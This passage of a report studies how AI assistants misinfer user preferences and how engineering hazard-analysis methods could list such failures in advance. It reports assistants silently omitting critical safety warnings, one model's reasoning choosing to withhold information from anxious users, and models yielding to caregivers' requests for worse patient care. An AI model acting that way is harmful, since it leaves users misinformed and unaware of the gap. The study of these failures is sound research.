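Most answers that missed a critical item gave no sign that they had left anything out, so a user would not know to ask for it. The share was 78% to 96% with the note about short answers and 75% to 94% with the models' own notes. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so checking its facts would not reveal the gap. Cahyono also found that some models can save a preference from outside content instead of from the user, and that it then affects later answers in a similar way.

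The results for the anxious remark are weaker than they appear in the table, because part of the increase comes from having any earlier chat. Adding the remark to the same chat produced a clear increase only for DeepSeek, of 8 percentage points. The evidence is therefore strong that models infer a general trait from a remark, but much weaker that the inferred trait makes them omit warnings.

An assistant that leaves out a warning for someone who asked for short answers may be following the request rather than misinferring a preference, since a short answer has to omit something. Length explains much of the effect. Across the five models, notes that the user prefers short answers raised the share of answers missing a critical item by 14 points, but by only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of the same length.

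That defence is less convincing for Gemini and DeepSeek, whose answers still missed critical items more often at the same length, by 10 and 6 points respectively. Short answers also have room for critical items. In the generator scenario, Gemini told the user in 23 words to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. An assistant that omits the warning acts as if the user prefers a slightly shorter answer to a warning about a deadly gas, but asking for short answers doesn't imply that preference.

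DeepSeek's written reasoning gives more direct evidence that the model inferred something about what the user wanted or could cope with. When the notes described the user as anxious, 61% to 78% of its reasoning traces included a decision to leave out specific information because of the user, compared with 1% without such a note.

Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder condition, where the notes described an anxious user who prefers short answers and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was a standing instruction never to omit information that could affect the user's decision, safety, money or legal position, and to say so if the answer left out details. The share of answers that omitted information without saying so fell to between 2% and 8%, but most of the missing information was still left out. DeepSeek's answers missed a critical item 47% of the time without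 the instruction and 31% with it. Gemini's rate fell from 68% to 58%, and GPT-6 Luna's stayed at 26%.

The second remedy has two stages. The model first lists one to three points that the user must know, using the question and the facts but not the notes on what the user is like. It then writes the simple answer, which must include those points. This reduced DeepSeek's rate to 19%, Gemini's to 44% and Luna's to 17%. It worked better than the instruction for every model except Haiku, for which the two did equally well, and it requires one extra call to the model. It also reduced how often DeepSeek chose on the user's behalf, from 60% of the relevant answers to 15%. Every model's rate was still higher than it was without the notes.

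The two-stage remedy stops an inference about the user from deciding which warnings the user gets, but it does not correct the inference if it is wrong. It is useful when nobody can check the notes, but it would not have helped the traveller, because the choice of honeymoon flight was entirely a matter of taste.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the scenarios and GPT-6.1 Terra checked them. Cahyono, the only human reviewer, is not an expert in the 25 fields the scenarios cover, so the benchmark may overstate how critical some items are. The two judges often disagreed about whether an answer had signalled a gap, although Cahyono counted an omission as silent only when neither judge found a signal.

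It is also unclear how much harm the omissions do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and planned what to do after reading an answer, in every condition 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, even when the answers were full. Luna presumably already knows about carbon monoxide, but a real user may not, and nobody has yet run the test with people.

### Whose preference the assistant follows

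Notes about "the user" are also risky when the user is asking on someone else's behalf. If a daughter asks about her father's care, the conversation contains her wishes but may not contain his. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) use the CareDistance benchmark to study this situation. The models it tests have no saved notes, so it measures only whether they keep track of whose preference a message expresses.

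CareDistance has 450 cases drawn from clinical guidelines and professional reference works, split equally among older adults, children and animals. A model playing the doctor or vet advises a simulated caregiver for up to five turns. The caregiver either asks neutral questions or keeps requesting a treatment that the sources show is worse for the patient. Mishra and colleagues count how often a model that first answered well gives inappropriate advice within those five turns.

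Across six models, the request for worse care raised that rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. The rate rose from 3.9% to 33.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 19.3% to 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Giving in to a bad request is sycophancy, which does not require any mistake about what people want. The evidence on misinference comes from 112 of the eldercare cases, in which the same request came either from the patient or from the patient's adult child. The request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 points when it came from the child. This difference could easily be due to chance. The models also seldom asked what the patient wanted or recommended checking. They did so in 12.6% of the replies where their advice first became inappropriate, and in 17.5% of fifth replies where it had stayed appropriate.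 These figures cover one reply per conversation, so they exclude any earlier questions.

This shows that the models gave the daughter's wishes about as much weight as they would have given her father's, mostly without finding out what his were. It does not show that they believed he shared her wishes. A patient who understands the consequences may turn down a treatment that the guidelines favour, and an adviser should usually accept that, but the daughter does not gain the same authority by being the user. Mishra and colleagues cite American Medical Association guidance that decisions made on a patient's behalf should follow the patient's known wishes or best interests.

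These effects are probably overestimated. A language model judged the advice, and two medical trainees checked 60 conversations. On the matched conversations in that sample, the request for worse care increased inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees, but by 46.7 points according to the automatic judge. In the children's cases, adding an instruction to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences helped somewhat. When the caregiver also pressed the request in a particular style, such as by expressing fear or guilt, the instruction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate advice from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%.

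### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient cannot say what he wants because he is unconscious or has dementia, doctors usually ask relatives to decide as he would have. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review which found that even close relatives rarely predict patients' wishes with more than 68% accuracy.

Some researchers therefore want software to predict a patient's preference, for example from data on other people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first proof of concept of a machine-learning predictor, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the main objection, that correlations with age, race or income are not the patient's own values. Even if 80% of similar patients would refuse a ventilator, a given patient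 may be one of the other 20%.

Group data can also misrepresent the group. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records, which show what people did but not why, could mistake distrust of hospitals for a wish to be resuscitated.

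The alternative is to train a language model on the individual patient's digital footprint, such as social-media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalised prediction and points out that these decisions often have no medically best answer, so they depend on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. But few people post much about treatments such as ventilation, and a model trained to predict what a patient would write may not predict what the patient would choose in intensive care.

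In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 saw a sample of choices between treatments and predicted others with 70.5% accuracy. In an experiment that varied the sample size, accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Accuracy was higher when the options differed more obviously, which is presumably when a doctor needs the least help.

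Whether GPT-4's 70.5% is a large improvement depends on the baseline. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which also tested GPT-4, puts the accuracy of typical caregivers at 50%, no better than guessing. GPT-4's score is 20.5 percentage points above that figure but only 2.5 points above 68%.

It is also unclear how much of this accuracy reflects knowledge of the individual. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* notes that the figure of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences. If most patients would choose the same option, a model can do well by always predicting that option, but it will be wrong for the patients who differ. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* reports that GPT-4's predictions agreed with expected utility theory, the textbook account of rational choice under risk. Liu and colleagues found a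 similar assumption in GPT-4o, but real patients may not choose this way.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that clinical language models differ in the values they favour by default and in how much they respond when a patient states a preference. Two hospitals using different models could therefore give the same patient different advice, even if the patient has stated a preference.

*Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* (Graus, Broekman and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison with human professionals. It followed patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch hospitals. The options were two kinds of chemotherapy, FOLFIRINOX and NABGEM, or supportive care, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer. Oncologists recorded the treatment they advised after the first consultation, and 59 patients stated a preference after using an online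 guide to the options.

| Patient's preference | Patients | Oncologist preferred something else |
|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX | 27 | 2 (7%) |
| NABGEM | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Supportive care | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| All | 59 | 22 (37%) |

Nobody asked the oncologists to guess what their patients wanted, so these disagreements are not failed predictions. Some patients may have changed their minds between the consultation and the online guide. Some oncologists may have named the best treatment for a patient who wanted active treatment. The 90% figure is based on ten people. It is probably higher than it would be among all patients, because those who clearly needed only supportive care were unlikely to receive the guide.

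An assistant that assumed every patient wanted what the oncologist advised would be right for 37 of the 59 patients (63%), close to the 68% for relatives. But it would be wrong for nine of the ten patients who wanted no chemotherapy. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal this, so tests of preference predictors should also report accuracy for each treatment that patients wanted.

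## Methods for listing failure modes in advance

Engineers who design chemical plants and aircraft use set procedures to list possible failures before the system is built, so they don't have to discover them through accidents. A team building an assistant can apply the same procedures to the assistant's inferences about users.

Suppose an assistant is helping a self-employed carpenter choose between two health insurance plans. Basic has a premium of $200 a month, and he pays the first $6,000 of each year's medical bills himself (his deductible). Plus has a premium of $450 a month and a deductible of $1,000. For simplicity, the insurer pays everything above the deductible. In a year without medical bills, Basic costs him $2,400 and Plus costs $5,400. Plus is cheaper if his bills exceed $4,000, and it saves him $2,000 if they reach $6,000 or more.

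He has had Basic for three years and made almost no claims. The assistant infers that he prefers a low premium to a low deductible and recommends Basic again. But he has put off treatment for a painful knee because he would have had to pay for it himself. He would rather have Plus and be able to see a doctor without dreading the bill.

### Failure, cause and harm

A failure mode is a specific way a step of the inference can go wrong. Here, the assistant treats the user's lack of claims as a lack of interest in seeing doctors. The cause is that its records show the visits he made but not the ones he skipped. The harm is that he goes another year without treatment, or gets it and pays up to $2,000 more than he would have under Plus.

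These distinctions come from engineering. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as the way a failure appears to an observer, and a failure cause as the basic reason for it. It describes a failure's effects on the part itself, the next level up, and the whole system. In the carpenter's case, the assistant infers a false preference, so it ranks the plans wrongly and he buys the wrong one.

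A list of failure modes is hard to use if it mixes up errors, causes and harms. "The user gets the wrong plan" is a harm that a dozen errors could produce, so testers don't know what to look for. "The training data are biased" is a cause, and testers can't predict from it what the assistant will do. "The assistant treats few insurance claims as little interest in care" is an error they can test for by inventing a user who avoids doctors because of the cost.

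The word "observes" in the military definition is awkward for preferences, because the carpenter may never find out that the assistant misjudged him. The standard calls a failure undetectable if the operator has no means of noticing it.

### Checking one part at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. For each part, a team asks how it could fail and what would happen if it did. The car industry's current version comes from a joint handbook by AIAG and VDA, its American and German trade associations. The software company PTC lists the seven steps of this version as planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation.

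For the insurance assistant, the team could use the five steps of inference as the structure, from collecting evidence to making a recommendation. They write down what each step should do, and then how it could fail. The table gives one failure for each step.

| Step | Failure | Wrong advice | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Misses an email from a knee surgeon | Basic, as if he planned no treatment | The email is missing from a list of the messages used |
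| Attributing | Takes his wife's wish to keep seeing Dr Lee as his own | A more expensive plan that covers Dr Lee | His wife's name is on the message |
| Interpreting | Treats few claims as little interest in care | Basic | He says he skipped visits because of the cost |
| Carrying over | Applies his choice of a high deductible for his van to his health | Basic | Asked about each separately, he gives different answers |
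| Recommending | Renews Basic without asking, although the evidence is weak | Another year on Basic | Shown both plans side by side, he picks Plus |

FMEA works well for failures like the wife's message, because one step gives a wrong output and the team can trace its consequences.

In the risk analysis, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where a high score means the failure is hard to detect. Teams used to multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, but Quality Digest (2020) shows that this can give a deadly fault the same number as a minor one. A fault with scores of 10, 8 and 3 can kill a customer, although inspectors catch almost all cases. Its risk priority number is 240, the same as for a fault with scores of 3, 8 and 10 that usually reaches the customer but is only a minor annoyance.

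The older method had a partial safeguard, since any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention regardless of its risk priority number. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), the new handbook replaces that number with an action priority, which gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

That order makes sense for brakes, because a factory inspector can measure a brake disc. Detection should probably rank higher for inferred preferences. Only the carpenter could catch the assistant's mistake, and he sees a recommendation with a sensible reason attached ("You have chosen this plan three times"). If he misses the mistake, the assistant can repeat it every year.

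The occurrence score is also hard to estimate, because the team would have to know what people with few claims prefer to tell how often the assistant misreads them. A survey of a few hundred users would help. Without one, the scores are guesses that the team can use to decide what to work on first, but not to measure risk.

The military standard explicitly excludes software, so applying FMEA to steps of inference takes the method beyond the standard's scope. According to the Department of Defense, probably the greatest criticism of these analyses was that they did little to improve designs, mainly because engineers did them too late or in isolation from the design work. If the insurance assistant is analyzed only a week before launch, the result will probably be a longer disclaimer rather than a change to the design.

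The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) point out that FMEA can also miss combinations of failures. Suppose the assistant misses the surgeon's email or forgets its routine question about planned treatment. Either failure alone does no harm, because the assistant can still learn about the treatment the other way. A team that considers one failure at a time could therefore reasonably dismiss both, but the carpenter would get bad advice if they happened together.

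### Working backwards from a harm

Fault trees help a team find combinations of events that could cause a harm. The team puts the harm at the top and lists the events that could directly cause it. It then does the same for each of those events, and stops when it reaches events that it can test or prevent. At each branching, it records whether the event above requires all of the events below (AND) or any one of them (OR).

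A small tree for the carpenter might look like this. He buys Basic although he would rather have Plus, which requires both of the following:

- The assistant recommends Basic, for any one of three reasons:
  - it misreads his past choices
  - it has the wrong price for Plus
  - it misses the surgeon's email AND does not ask about planned treatment
- He accepts the recommendation, for either of two reasons:
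  - the assistant doesn't mention the deductible
  - he assumes that it has read the email

The team can now list the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has six, because each of the three reasons for the recommendation can combine with either of the two reasons for accepting it. Longer combinations are often less urgent, because more has to go wrong. The tree also shows where one change would help most. If the assistant always stated the deductible and listed the messages it had used, both reasons for accepting bad advice would become much less likely.

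A tree starts from the harm, so it also includes causes that are not misinferences, such as the wrong price for Plus. The team should fix these too, but count them separately.

If the team knows how likely each event is, it can calculate how likely the harm is. Suppose the assistant misses the email 20% of the time and fails to ask about treatment 20% of the time. If the two failures are independent, both happen 4% of the time. But they may have a common cause. If the assistant has already concluded that the carpenter has no interest in doctors, it may neither search for medical emails nor ask about treatment. Both failures could then happen together close to 20% of the time.

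Leveson and Thomas (2018) make a similar general criticism in *STPA Handbook*. They argue that methods based on chains of events assume that each event can depend only on its immediate neighbours and that there are no feedback loops. To calculate probabilities, these methods also have to treat failures as random, but software and human failures aren't random. Leveson and Thomas are promoting a rival method, but their criticism is sound for an assistant whose steps all depend on one picture of the user.

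The team also has to think of a harm before it can build a tree for it. The tree above doesn't cover the carpenter's apprentice, who is 22, healthy and happy to take risks. If the assistant misreads his one hospital visit and recommends Plus, he will pay $3,000 more than he needed to in a year without bills. The team would need a separate tree for that harm.

### Guide words

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, uses a list of guide words to help a team think of problems. Chemical engineers use it to go through a plant pipe by pipe. For each pipe, the team states what should happen there, then combines this with the guide words. For example, combining "more" with "flow" leads the team to ask what could cause too much flow.

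IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, also covers systems that are not physical, where a part can be a step in a procedure or even a clause in a contract. The team describes each part by its design intent, which is what the designers want it to do, and then searches for deviations from that intent.

For the interpretation step of the insurance assistant, the intent might be to use the carpenter's past choices and messages to estimate, before enrolment closes, how he weighs premium against deductible. *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* lists the seven guide words that teams use most often. The table applies them to this intent and adds "late", because the standard also provides for guide words about time and order.

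| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | Finds too little evidence and silently assumes that he wants the cheapest plan |
| More | Treats one remark about a tight month as a strict spending limit |
| Less | Treats "I dread a big hospital bill" as a mild worry |
| As well as | Infers from the same choices that he also dislikes doctors |
| Part of | Weighs premium and deductible but ignores which doctors each plan covers |
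| Reverse | Takes his complaint about a $3,000 quote for his knee as a wish for a lower premium, when it is a reason to want a lower deductible |
| Other than | Estimates what carpenters of his age usually buy, not what he prefers |
| Late | Works out that he wants Plus the day after enrolment closes |

For every deviation, the team discusses its possible causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards are not good enough, the team records a problem and names someone to deal with it. The New South Wales guidelines warn against trying to solve problems during the meeting, because its purpose is to find them. They also recommend recording safeguards that already work, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for. For example, a designer who wants a shorter form might think the question "Do you expect any treatment next year?" is unnecessary.

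The team matters as much as the words. The guidelines suggest five to eight people with different skills, led by someone experienced and independent. For a chemical plant, the team includes the engineers who designed it and the manager who will run it. For the insurance assistant, it might include an insurance broker and someone who has regretted buying a plan, because well-paid software developers with generous benefits may never have skipped a doctor's appointment to save money.

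The work is slow because applying eight guide words to five steps takes at least 40 discussions, and most steps have more than one property worth discussing. According to the guidelines, the process becomes tedious, and sessions should last no more than half a day.

An FMEA team could easily overlook the last deviation in the table, because it can happen without any part failing. If the carpenter mentions his knee on the final evening of enrolment, the assistant updates its notes overnight, as designed, but enrolment has closed by morning. A team that uses the word "late" as a prompt would find this case directly.

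HAZOP is much weaker when the design intent itself is mistaken. According to the guidelines, the guide words will explore "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the intent. The intent above rests on the assumption that the carpenter's past choices show how he weighs premium against deductible. That assumption is false if he chose from a web page that listed only premiums. The assistant would then do exactly what its designers intended, so a team looking for deviations would find none.

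### Control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can identify hazards that arise without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Washington state, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices, working as designed, disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The cars then blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

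STPA has four steps. In the first, the team decides which losses it wants to prevent and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to them. For the insurance assistant, two losses are that the carpenter pays more than he would have chosen to and that he goes without care he wants. The hazard is that he has a plan he ranks below another one available to him. This doesn't harm him every year, but it will if his knee gets worse, and a state counts as a hazard if it would cause a loss under the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because people find it harder to notice what is missing from a long list.

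The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Suppose the assistant can renew plans on the carpenter's behalf. He controls the assistant through instructions and corrections, and it controls his enrolment. Its feedback is his claims, his messages and his answers to its questions. His feedback is a notice that his plan has been renewed.

In the third step, the team goes through each action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

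- **The controller doesn't act.** The assistant fails to suggest a change of plan when the carpenter expects surgery.
- **The controller acts when it shouldn't.** It renews Basic when he would rather have Plus.
- **The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.** It renews Basic on the first day of enrolment, a week before he sees the surgeon.
- **The controller stops too soon or continues too long.** It hides plans above $300 a month because he once said that money was tight, and still hides them two years later.

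Each entry has to describe the true situation, not what the controller believes. In the handbook's example, an automatic brake engaging during take-off is an unsafe control action, while the controller's incorrect belief that the aircraft is landing belongs among the causes. This rule is useful for preferences because the team has to write "when he would rather have Plus" and so imagine someone whose wishes differ from what the assistant infers.

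Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. If they are right, every unsafe renewal fits under one of them, but the team may still have missed some situations in which a renewal would be unsafe.

The fourth step asks why an unsafe action might occur. A common reason is a flaw in the process model, which is the controller's picture of the thing it controls. For the assistant, this includes its picture of the carpenter's preferences. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which such a picture can become wrong, and each has an equivalent here:

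1. The controller receives incorrect information, such as a claim that belongs to another customer.
2. It receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it, as with his small number of claims.
3. Information doesn't arrive when needed, because the surgeon's office sends its letter after the renewal.
4. The necessary information doesn't exist in the system, because nobody records the appointments that he decided not to make.

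The control diagram also shows a loop. The assistant renews Basic, which has a high deductible, so the carpenter avoids doctors and makes few claims, and because he makes few claims, the assistant renews Basic again. The diagram treats the claims as feedback on the assistant's own action, while a fault tree would cut the loop at some point and treat them as evidence that was there from the start.

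The carpenter is also a controller, so his understanding of the situation can be wrong too. He may let the renewal go through because he thinks the assistant has read the surgeon's letter. The assistant may take his silence as approval, so that each relies on the other to notice the problem.

In many comparisons, according to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found every scenario that the traditional methods found, as well as others that they missed, at lower cost. Leveson and Thomas are describing their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for details. Finding the causes takes some skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of the last step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

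The second item in the list of causes, "misinterprets correct information", is the weak point for misinferred preferences. It describes almost every error in the assistant's reading of the carpenter's choices and doesn't identify which misreading to look for. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions among the things that STPA can help to anticipate, so a good analyst may well ask about them. But the method doesn't supply the assumptions, so the team has to look for them in the choice model.

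### Negating the assumptions

A fifth procedure is specific to inference, and it starts from the choice model's assumptions. It works as follows:

1. Write down each assumption as a plain sentence about the user.
2. Negate it.
3. Describe an ordinary person for whom the negation is true, and what that person would do.
4. Feed this behaviour to the assistant, and see what it infers and recommends.
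5. Compare the result with what the person wants, and find a question or record that would reveal the difference.

Suppose the insurance assistant uses the Boltzmann model and starts with a probability of one half that the carpenter prefers Basic and one half that he prefers Plus. With β at 1 and a difference in utility of 1, a person chooses the preferred plan 73% of the time, so each record of Basic multiplies the odds that he prefers it by about 2.7. After three years of Basic, the odds are about 20 to 1, or 95%. The designers allow the assistant to renew a plan without asking when the probability that the customer prefers it is at least 90%.

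One assumption is that the carpenter made three choices. Its negation is that he made fewer. He might have chosen Basic once, after which the insurer renewed it automatically and he threw the letters away. His records would look the same, but they would contain only one choice, which supports a probability of 73%. At 73%, the assistant would have had to ask him, so counting the renewals as choices changes what it does, even though Basic is the more likely favourite either way.

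This assumption is easy to miss because it isn't in the formula for a single choice and enters only when the assistant multiplies the odds three times. The assistant can correct for it by using the insurer's record of which renewals were automatic. If it can't get that record, it can ask, "Did you pick this plan again last year, or did it just continue?"

Another assumption is that he knew the deductibles when he chose. If the web page had shown only premiums, people who prefer Basic and people who prefer Plus would have been equally likely to pick Basic. Even his original choice would then be no evidence of his preference, and the correct probability would still be 50%. The assistant would nevertheless infer 95% and renew the plan. The HAZOP team had no deviation for this case because the mistake was part of the design intent.

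The team should negate the other assumptions in the same way: that both plans were available, that he cared only about premium and deductible, that he made the choice himself, that he still wants the same thing, and that he has a settled preference at all. Some negations will be harmless. Suppose he chose Basic because the insurer's office was nearby, and that office has since closed. The assistant is then wrong about his reasons, but if he is healthy and would take Basic anyway, its advice is still right. In the fourth step, the team separates such cases from the ones that need work.

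Failure modes are harder to list in advance for a language model because nobody has written its assumptions down. The team can still guess them and test the guesses. For example, it could describe two users to the model who differ only in whether their plans renewed automatically, and check whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the model is either treating automatic renewals as choices or ignoring renewals in both cases. Testing a third user with no history would show which.

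Negating the choice model's assumptions does not reveal faults elsewhere in the system. The model assumes nothing about email, so a team that looked only at those assumptions would never discover that the search had missed the surgeon's message. An FMEA would catch that fault in its first row. A team with only one afternoon should probably still start with the assumptions, because ordinary software testing finds faults like a missed email but not wrong assumptions about people. With another day, the team could add a short HAZOP of the remaining steps.

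### Google's eight known errors

Venkatachary lists eight errors that Google knew about when it launched Personal Intelligence. These errors allow a rough check of the five methods against a real product. The table gives Google's examples and the prompt that most obviously leads to each.

| Error on Google's list | Google's example | What would have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-personalisation | A user with a marathon coming up asks about socks and gets only running socks | HAZOP: "more", applied to carrying over |
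| Another person's preferences | Concert tickets bought for a brother | FMEA of the attribution step |
| Incomplete information | A summary of last month covers a fraction of the user's activities | HAZOP: "part of", applied to collecting |
| Mixed-up timelines | An application deadline seems to have passed when it is still to come | HAZOP: guide words about time |
| Misread relationships | A mother appears as a grandmother | FMEA of the attribution step |
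| Missed life changes | An anniversary dinner with a former partner | Negating "the user's life is as it was" |
| Incorrect assumptions | The sequel to a book that the user returned the next day | Negating "the user kept what they bought" |
| Overlooked corrections | A steakhouse, a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | STPA: the controller ignores correct feedback |

So the methods could have identified all eight errors. The table has no row for fault trees, but a fault tree that started from "Gemini books a table for a couple who have divorced" would lead to several of these errors together, such as the model missing the divorce and then overlooking the user's correction.

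This is weak evidence for the methods, because anyone who already knows the errors can find a guide word for each, and "more" or "other than" will fit almost anything. A fair test would be to give the design to a team that had never seen Google's list and count how many of the eight errors the team wrote down.

Looking for failure modes that the methods produce but the list lacks is more informative than the reverse comparison. The clearest gap is misreading why someone does something. The nearest entry is "incorrect assumptions", but Venkatachary explains it as treating a record of a transaction as a completed action. That covers the returned book but not the carpenter or the parent in Google's own announcement, because the carpenter did make few claims and the parent did go to the golf course.

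The list also leaves out users who have no settled preference and users whose options were limited, such as someone who always flies with one airline because no other serves the local airport.

Feedback loops are also missing. In Venkatachary's trip-planning example, Gemini looks up past restaurant reservations to understand what the user loves. If Gemini suggested some of those restaurants, the reservations partly reflect its own earlier guesses. An STPA team would ask whether the system can tell those reservations from the ones the user thought of alone.

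Google presents the eight as "some of the key technical challenges" it is working on, so a missing item doesn't show that its engineers overlooked it. But nearly all of the eight lead to replies that users can recognise as wrong, because they know that they are divorced, that they returned the book or that the woman in the email is their mother. Venkatachary asks for feedback to identify new problems, alongside Google's internal testing, and feedback is good at finding errors of this kind. The carpenter is unlikely to send any, because he would see a recommendation for the plan he has had for three years, and nothing in it would look like a mistake.

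## How complete such lists are

A team that applies all five procedures to the insurance assistant may end up with a hundred entries. The effort makes most sense if a careful list, made in advance, covers the failures that matter, but the number of entries can't show that it does, because a team cannot count the failures it missed. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes an FMEA of intensive care at two hospitals, which produced 378 potential failures at one and 184 at the other. The paper concludes that the method is highly capable of identifying "all potential failure modes", which those counts can't support.

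*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes the weaker claim that developers need a systematic method to be highly certain they have missed no significant risk. This could be true even if teams that follow such a method still miss many risks.

The research on how much lists of failure modes miss comes from medicine and engineering. None of the studies below concerns inferred preferences, and nobody seems to have repeated them for an assistant that infers what its users want.

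### Complete on paper

A list is complete relative to a model if it has an entry for everything in the model, such as the negation of every assumption the team wrote down. It is complete relative to the world if it includes every way the assistant could actually misread someone. A team can check that it has negated each written assumption, but this check will not find assumptions that nobody wrote down.

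Suppose the insurance team has negated all seven of its assumptions about the carpenter. Each autumn, the assistant asks him whether he expects any treatment. He says no, because he wrongly thinks the insurer will see his answer and raise his premium. The assistant counts the answer as more evidence for Basic. The team never wrote down the assumption "he believes his answers are private", so it couldn't negate it. It could add "nothing else about him matters" as an eighth assumption, but testers couldn't tell from the negation, "something else matters", what kind of user to invent.

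Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool with the same limitation, in which a language model carries out an STPA. For every control action in the diagram, the tool creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction". But the model has no such slots when it writes the losses, the hazards and the diagram. If its diagram shows the assistant renewing plans but not choosing which plan to display first, the tool creates four slots for renewal and none for that choice.

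Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on its own design to see whether it would recover 29 safety principles they had set for such tools. Two strong models together recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Both pairs worked under the same slot rule, so the rule did not make up for what the weaker models left out. But the scoring program searched for particular wording, so it may have missed principles that a model expressed differently.

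### Two teams, one process

The method does not fully determine the list, so two competent teams can apply it to the same process and list mostly different failures. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, compared two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. The teams followed the same ground rules and described the process in similar steps. Each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

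Shebl reports this as an overlap of 17%, which is the 17 shared failures divided by all 100 entries. Since the shared failures appear twice, the lists contain 83 different failures, and each team found 34% of what the other found. A hospital relying on only one team would have missed 33 failures that the other team found.

The teams also disagreed about what to fix. No failure was among the five highest-scoring on both lists. A manager who acted on every risk priority number of 168 or more would have dealt with three failures from the first team's list, where 168 was the highest score, or 34 from the second team's.

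Shebl suggests the members' jobs may explain some of the differences. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the second had four pharmacists and added two pharmacy reviews. With only two teams, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from their composition.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the nine that both teams missed were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports. The researchers also asked 56 health professionals to review the results. Only three replied, but one pointed out further omissions, including failures to check for allergies.

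The figure of 59% depends on what counts as the same failure. According to Shebl's thesis, one team listed "failure to administer drug at correct time", and the other mentioned a missed dose as a possible effect of unclear changes to a prescription. If either entry counts as covering omitted doses, the lists covered 20 of the 22 incidents, or 91%. The stricter count seems more useful for planning tests, because a check for late doses might not detect a dose that nobody gave. Teams listing preference errors would face the same choice. The entry "Misreads a lack of claims" could cover both a man who can't afford to see a doctor and a man who distrusts doctors, but only the first would benefit from a lower deductible.

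Incident reports are also an incomplete record of what goes wrong. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) warns that voluntary aviation reports favour hazards that occurred, that somebody noticed and that people survived. Reports of preference errors would be incomplete mainly because users like the carpenter often don't notice the errors. A company that checked its list against complaints would therefore probably overestimate the list's coverage, since the errors that users notice are also the easiest for a team to imagine.

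### Estimating what both teams missed

Two overlapping lists give a rough idea of how many failures are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a researcher marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. For failure lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of failures on both.

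Suppose two teams list 20 and 15 failures for the insurance assistant, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20. If its 15 are also half of all the failures that exist, there are 30 in total. Together the lists contain 25 different failures, so about 5 are unlisted.

For Shebl's two teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which 64 are on neither list. If a more lenient reader had matched 25 failures instead of 17, the estimate would be 100, with 25 unlisted.

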